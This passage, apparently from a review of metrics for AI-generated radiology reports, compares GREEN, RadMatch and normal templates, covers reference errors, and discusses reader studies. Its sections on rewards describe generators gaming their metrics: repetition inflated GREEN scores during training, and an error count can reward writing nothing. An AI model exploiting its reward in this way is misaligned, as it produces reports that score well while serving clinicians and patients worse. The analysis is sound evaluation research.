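where $b$ is the slope of a regression of RadMatch's counts on the cheap scores. If the sample happens to contain unusually bad drafts, the cheap scores reveal this and the formula adjusts for it. With a correlation of $r$ between the two metrics, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of about $1 - r^2$. If $r$ is 0.7, a sample of 500 is as informative as one of about 1,000 without the correction.

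Sampling works badly for rare faults. If a generator makes a mistake in one report out of 100, a sample of 100 reports has a 63% chance of including it. A 95% chance requires about 300 reports, or about 1,500 if the mistake occurs in one report out of 500. Searching all the drafts for specific dangerous statements, such as that a pneumothorax is present, would help with faults that someone has already thought of.

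### Which criterion should yield

| Use | What should yield | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing models | Interpretability of each score | Rank models by a bare count, and keep records for a random sample |
| Finding a model's faults | Volume | Keep full records for a few hundred reports, and more if rare faults matter |
| Training | Interpretability of each score | Train on a number, and regularly check new drafts with full records |
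| Monitoring an installed generator | Interpretability of each score | Score every draft locally, check a sample each week, and keep more records after an alarm |
| Checking one draft before signing | Volume | Show the radiologist only the significant errors, with the rest available |

A metric shouldn't give up semantic understanding in any of these uses, but it can sometimes be weaker at one part of it, judging which errors are clinically significant. A group that only wants to know whether a new version of a model makes fewer mistakes overall could use a judge like Jev, which is weak on significance. But a radiologist with a minute to check a draft needs to know which errors matter.

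Privacy limits the choice of cheap metrics for monitoring. Jev costs very little, but using it means sending every report to an outside company. A single call to an open judge on the hospital's own computers avoids this, and would probably still be much faster than producing a full record.

Giving up explanations is riskiest in training, because a model will exploit any weakness in its reward. Corbière and colleagues tested one such weakness by repeating the whole text of each ReXVal candidate report, which adds no information. GREEN's average score still rose by 0.08. RadMatch's count rose by only 0.02 errors per report and didn't change for 94.5% of reports, because a repeated finding matches the same reference finding again. Corbière and colleagues didn't run this test on the single call, so a developer who wants to train on its count should run it first.

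## What a metric can miss while meeting all three criteria

A metric that compared every finding correctly, recorded each decision and scored a million reports overnight would still treat the radiologist's report as correct. A good score also would not show that the generated report had helped anyone.

### When the reference is wrong

If the radiologist in the invented case missed an 8 mm nodule in the right lung, the reference report would omit it. Candidate C copies that report and adds the nodule. GREEN should give it 4/5, or 0.8, and RadMatch should count one significant error. An exact copy of the reference gets a perfect score from both. Both metrics compare the texts correctly, and RadMatch's record shows that the nodule caused the penalty, but the more accurate draft gets the lower score.

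Estimates of how often radiologists make mistakes vary widely. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* cites discrepancy rates of 3% to 5% in everyday practice. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviews 101 studies, including one on chest X-rays in which the false-negative rate was 17.8% for radiologists' reports and 18.5% for AI reports.

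If 5% of reference reports omitted one significant finding, a perfect generator would appear to make 0.05 errors per report. That is small compared with the best model on MIMIC-CXR, which makes 2.08. But the best model on IU-Xray makes only 0.37, and if 17.8% of references omitted a finding, a perfect generator would appear to make 0.178, about half as many. Reference errors therefore matter more as generators improve. A generator that found more than radiologists do could rank below one that imitated them.

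A reference can also contain information the generator wasn't given. Impressions often draw on the patient's history, which is why *RadSEM* scores only Findings. Even Findings mention changes since earlier scans. Corbière and colleagues gave the models no earlier scans, yet RadMatch counts a significant error when a draft doesn't say that an important finding is new. These errors had little effect on their CT results, since ignoring them lowered the count by at most 0.11 per report.

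An alternative is to check each statement against the image. *RadSEM* describes metrics that do part of this by comparing the locations of findings in the image as well as their descriptions in the reports. These metrics rely on marked anatomical regions and a fixed list of chest X-ray findings, so extending them to another type of scan requires new annotations.

A judge model that could read the image would need neither the marked regions nor a reference report. Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) considered this approach in *CheXalign* but used reference reports because a good image-reading judge is hard to obtain. A model that could reliably tell whether a nodule was present could also write that part of the report. A judge trained on the same images as the generator might also make the same mistakes, and so approve them.

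Radiologists can check the images, but this takes time. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), radiologists working without AI took an average of 189 seconds to report a radiograph. At that pace, it would take about 123 hours to re-report the 2,347 studies in the MIMIC-CXR test set.

Checking only the disputed claims would take less work. CheXagent-2, the best model on MIMIC-CXR, made 0.63 unsupported or misstated significant claims per report, or about 1,480 in total. A radiologist could compare a random 200 of these with the images and estimate how many were true. This requires a metric that lists the claims. The check would not reveal abnormalities that both reports missed, and it could raise the generator's score but not lower it, because the radiologist would not check statements on which the two reports agree.

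### Does the draft beat a normal template?

Corbière and colleagues compared the models with the normal template that a radiologist might otherwise edit, because a count of 2.08 significant errors per report doesn't show whether the draft is worth having. They built the templates from normal reports in the training data. For MIMIC-CXR, they used the most common normal Findings section, with one sentence removed.

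For the best model on each dataset, the table splits the significant errors per report into findings the draft missed or contradicted and claims it invented or misstated.

| Dataset | Report | Missed or contradicted | Invented or misstated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-ray) | Template | 2.48 | 0.05 | 2.53 |
| | CheXagent-2 | 1.45 | 0.63 | 2.08 |
| CT-RATE (chest CT) | Template | 1.85 | 0.26 | 2.11 |
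| | NV-Reason-CT | 1.29 | 0.38 | 1.67 |
| Merlin-CT (abdominal CT) | Template | 5.34 | 0.00 | 5.34 |
| | nnFoundationViT | 4.07 | 1.31 | 5.38 |
| AMOS-MM (abdominal CT) | Template | 2.41 | 0.00 | 2.41 |
| | NV-Reason-CT | 2.24 | 0.55 | 2.79 |

To beat the template, a model has to avoid more of the template's misses than it adds false claims. CheXagent-2 avoids 1.03 misses per report and adds 0.58 false claims. On AMOS-MM, NV-Reason-CT avoids 0.17 misses per report and adds 0.55 false claims. In 38 of the 41 combinations of CT model and dataset, the model did statistically worse than the template. The exceptions were nnFoundationViT, which tied with the template on Merlin-CT and beat it on CT-RATE, and NV-Reason-CT, which also beat it on CT-RATE.

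The template also shows how hard a dataset is. On IU-Xray, the template averages 0.38 errors per report and no model did statistically better, so even a count as low as 0.37 doesn't show that a model is good. CRIMSON builds a similar comparison into its scale, on which a normal report usually scores zero.

One objection is that missing a finding may be worse than inventing one, because a radiologist can delete a false claim but may not notice an omission. Corbière and colleagues tested other weights, and most of the 41 CT combinations still lost to the template. Seven beat it when a false claim counted half as much as a miss, and 13 did when it counted a quarter as much.

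Reference errors could also make the models look worse than they are. For the best model to tie with the template, 69% of its false claims on AMOS-MM would have to be discounted as errors, and 43% on CTRG-Chest, another chest CT dataset. About half those shares would be enough if the claims were true findings that the radiologist had left out, because the template would have missed them too. Radiologists probably don't omit that many significant findings, but this is hard to rule out without looking at the images.

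A third objection is that 27 of the 41 combinations paired a model with a dataset it hadn't trained on, and the model lost in all 27. The model also lost in 11 of the other 14. A generator trained on a hospital's own reports might therefore do better there than the overall result suggests, but it would probably still lose.

The template's rank varies across other metrics. It ranked first on GREEN for three of the four CT datasets, ahead of every model, but last on CheXbert F1 for both chest CT datasets. GREEN can credit the template's normal findings, while CheXbert F1 mostly rewards naming abnormalities, which a normal template never does. Anyone who reports a model's score should also report the template's score on the same metric.

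### Rewards that a generator can exploit

In *CheXalign*, Hein and colleagues used GREEN to train CheXagent, an earlier version of CheXagent-2. The model wrote four drafts for each of 80,000 chest X-rays, and GREEN scored them against the radiologists' reports. Training then made the model more likely to write the highest-scoring draft and less likely to write the lowest-scoring one.

Direct preference optimisation, the standard training method, lengthened the average draft from 55.8 words to 140.2, mostly through repetition. The radiologists' own reports averaged 58.4. The preferred drafts in the training data were only 6.9% longer than the rejected ones, so training greatly amplified a small bias. CheXagent-2's drafts grew much less, from 46.8 words to 60.9, about the length of a radiologist's report.

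A draft can raise its GREEN score by repeating correct findings, because extra matches dilute the effect of an error. A draft with three matches and one error scores 3/4, or 0.75. If it repeats the three correct findings and the judge model counts them again, the score rises to 6/7, or 0.86, with the error still there. In Corbière and colleagues' test, repeating the whole draft also raised the score, probably because the judge was more likely to recount matches than errors. If it had counted both twice, the score would have stayed the same.

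Hein and colleagues proposed a version that penalises drafts longer than the reference:

$$\text{LC-GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max\left(\frac{\text{words in candidate}}{\text{words in reference}},\; 1\right)}$$

If the draft with the repeated findings were twice as long as the reference, its score would fall from 0.86 to 0.43. Hein and colleagues used this score in place of GREEN only to choose among training settings, not to retrain the models, and that alone reduced the average draft to 68.7 words. But the formula also penalises a draft that is longer because it includes a finding the radiologist missed, and it doesn't penalise repetition in a draft no longer than the reference.

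Repeating a correct finding can't lower an error count, and adding doubtful findings usually raises it. When Corbière and colleagues added three hedged abnormal statements to each report, RadMatch's error count rose by 2.33.

However, a generator can often lower an error count by writing less. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that the patient has a pneumothorax. If it reports one, it can expect 0.7 errors, and if it says nothing, it can expect 0.3. A count that weights both errors equally therefore rewards silence about anything that is less likely than not, even though a doctor would certainly want to know about a 30% chance of a collapsed lung. If missing a finding cost $k$ times as much as inventing one, the generator would do better to report a finding whenever its probability exceeded

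$$\frac{1}{1 + k}$$

With $k$ set to 4, it would report the pneumothorax at any probability above 20%.

On Merlin-CT, NV-Reason-CT makes 5.80 significant errors per report, while an empty report has 5.40. A developer who trained the model on RadMatch's count of these errors could therefore improve its score by training it to write nothing. Corbière and colleagues tested padding but did not train a generator on the count, so it is unknown how far a real model would move toward writing empty reports.

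Other metrics have caused different problems when used as rewards. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* found that training on RadGraph F1 improved only that score and produced very short reports. *REVA-PO* (2026) repeated Delbrouck and colleagues' warning about ungrammatical strings of clinical terms, and found that models trained on RadGraph F1 did worse on other measures than models trained on BLEU-4.

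Agreement with radiologists may therefore be a poor guide to which metric makes the best reward. In *CheXalign*, training on BERTScore raised CheXagent's average CheXbert F1 from 47.9 to as much as 54.6, while training on GREEN raised it to 51.7 at most. With CheXagent-2, GREEN did slightly better than BERTScore. CheXbert covers only 14 labels, so these results don't show which reward produced the better reports overall.

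Developers can also write rules against known exploits. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) describes a reward that combines an F1 score for a list of findings, a smaller bonus for following the expected report structure, and a penalty for length. A draft that lists both "no finding" and an abnormality earns no reward for correctness. But the reward checks only the list for correctness, so the report's text could contradict the list without lowering the reward.

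### Does a better score help radiologists or patients?

Radiologists in a 12-hospital system reported 11,980 radiographs using AI drafts, and Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared these with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without drafts. The average time per report fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected or added to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without them.

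Other studies have found similar or larger savings:

- In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists took 120.6 seconds per report with drafts and 147.6 without, for 296 patients. Experts also rated the reports written with drafts slightly higher.
- *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* found that the median time for a chest X-ray report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For normal X-rays, it fell to 12 seconds.
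- Carey, in *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time*, describes a study of 52,230 CT scans in which drafts made reporting almost a quarter more efficient.

The CT result doesn't contradict the template comparison, because the hospital's own model wasn't among the 13 that Corbière and colleagues tested. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) made a direct comparison by having radiologists edit either a draft or a template for chest CT. The drafts saved time without reducing accuracy. But they were simulated, so the study shows what a good draft could do, not what current models achieve.

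The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. Huang, Zhu and Ni judged none of the 101 studies they reviewed to be at low risk of bias, and the outcomes differed too much to combine. In one study of brain MRI, AI assistance cut reading time from 61 to 53 seconds, but drafting the Impression increased editing time.

Saving time is not always good, either. Twelve seconds may be enough to confirm that an X-ray is normal, or it may mean that the radiologist has stopped looking carefully. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes a study in which five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays and approved more drafts without changes as the study went on. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence, which is reassuring only if the drafts were right.

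Some evidence suggests that drafts help radiologists notice more. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a study in which radiologists using drafts detected 90.8% of cases with a widened central chest outline, up from 84.3%, while reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. The study's corresponding author was employed by the developer.

Nobody seems to have shown that generators with better metric scores bring larger benefits. Most of these studies compare using one generator with using none, so they can't test this. The DeepSeek-based system, for example, had a RadGraph F1 of 25.8 on MIMIC-CXR and 58.6 on reports from Chinese hospitals, but neither score accounts for the 27 seconds it saved.

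Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues came closest to linking a metric to the time a draft saves. They calculated RadGraph F1 between drafts and final reports and separately analysed what predicted the time saved, but they don't report a link between the two in their main results. The median number of words radiologists changed was 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other radiographs, yet the researchers found no evidence that the time saved differed between the two groups. The amount of editing may therefore be a poor guide to how much time a draft saves.

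An error count also does not measure how easy each error is to notice. A radiologist would probably delete a mention of a hysterectomy from a man's report at once, but could easily miss "right" written in place of "left" in an otherwise accurate sentence about an effusion. Only the second error is likely to reach the patient's doctor, but RadMatch counts each as one significant error.

Researchers could directly test whether a metric's ranking predicts the time saved and the errors left in the final reports by repeating the design in *Astra* (2026) with several generators and a normal template. In that design, radiologists report the same CT scans with and without drafts, at least two weeks apart, and senior radiologists score the results without knowing which reports began as drafts.

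The best defence of metrics is that they only have to filter out bad systems before such trials. Corbière and colleagues tested more than 20 models, far too many for any hospital to try in practice, and they call for a reader study as the next step. A metric used this way doesn't need to predict how many seconds a draft will save. For example, RadMatch's records showed that Merlin reports hysterectomies in men, without any radiologist having to work with its drafts.

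This defence is convincing for clearly bad generators, but less so for close decisions. A low score could rule out a generator that finds what radiologists miss, and nobody would then run the trial that would show its value. Filtering can also favour systems that exploit the metric, even if nobody trains on it directly. *CheXalign* chose the training settings with the highest GREEN score, and this alone was enough to select the version that wrote 140 words. Developers can reduce this risk by filtering with a different metric from the one they used in training. Before rejecting a generator that scores slightly below the template, they should also have a radiologist check a sample of its unsupported claims against the images.
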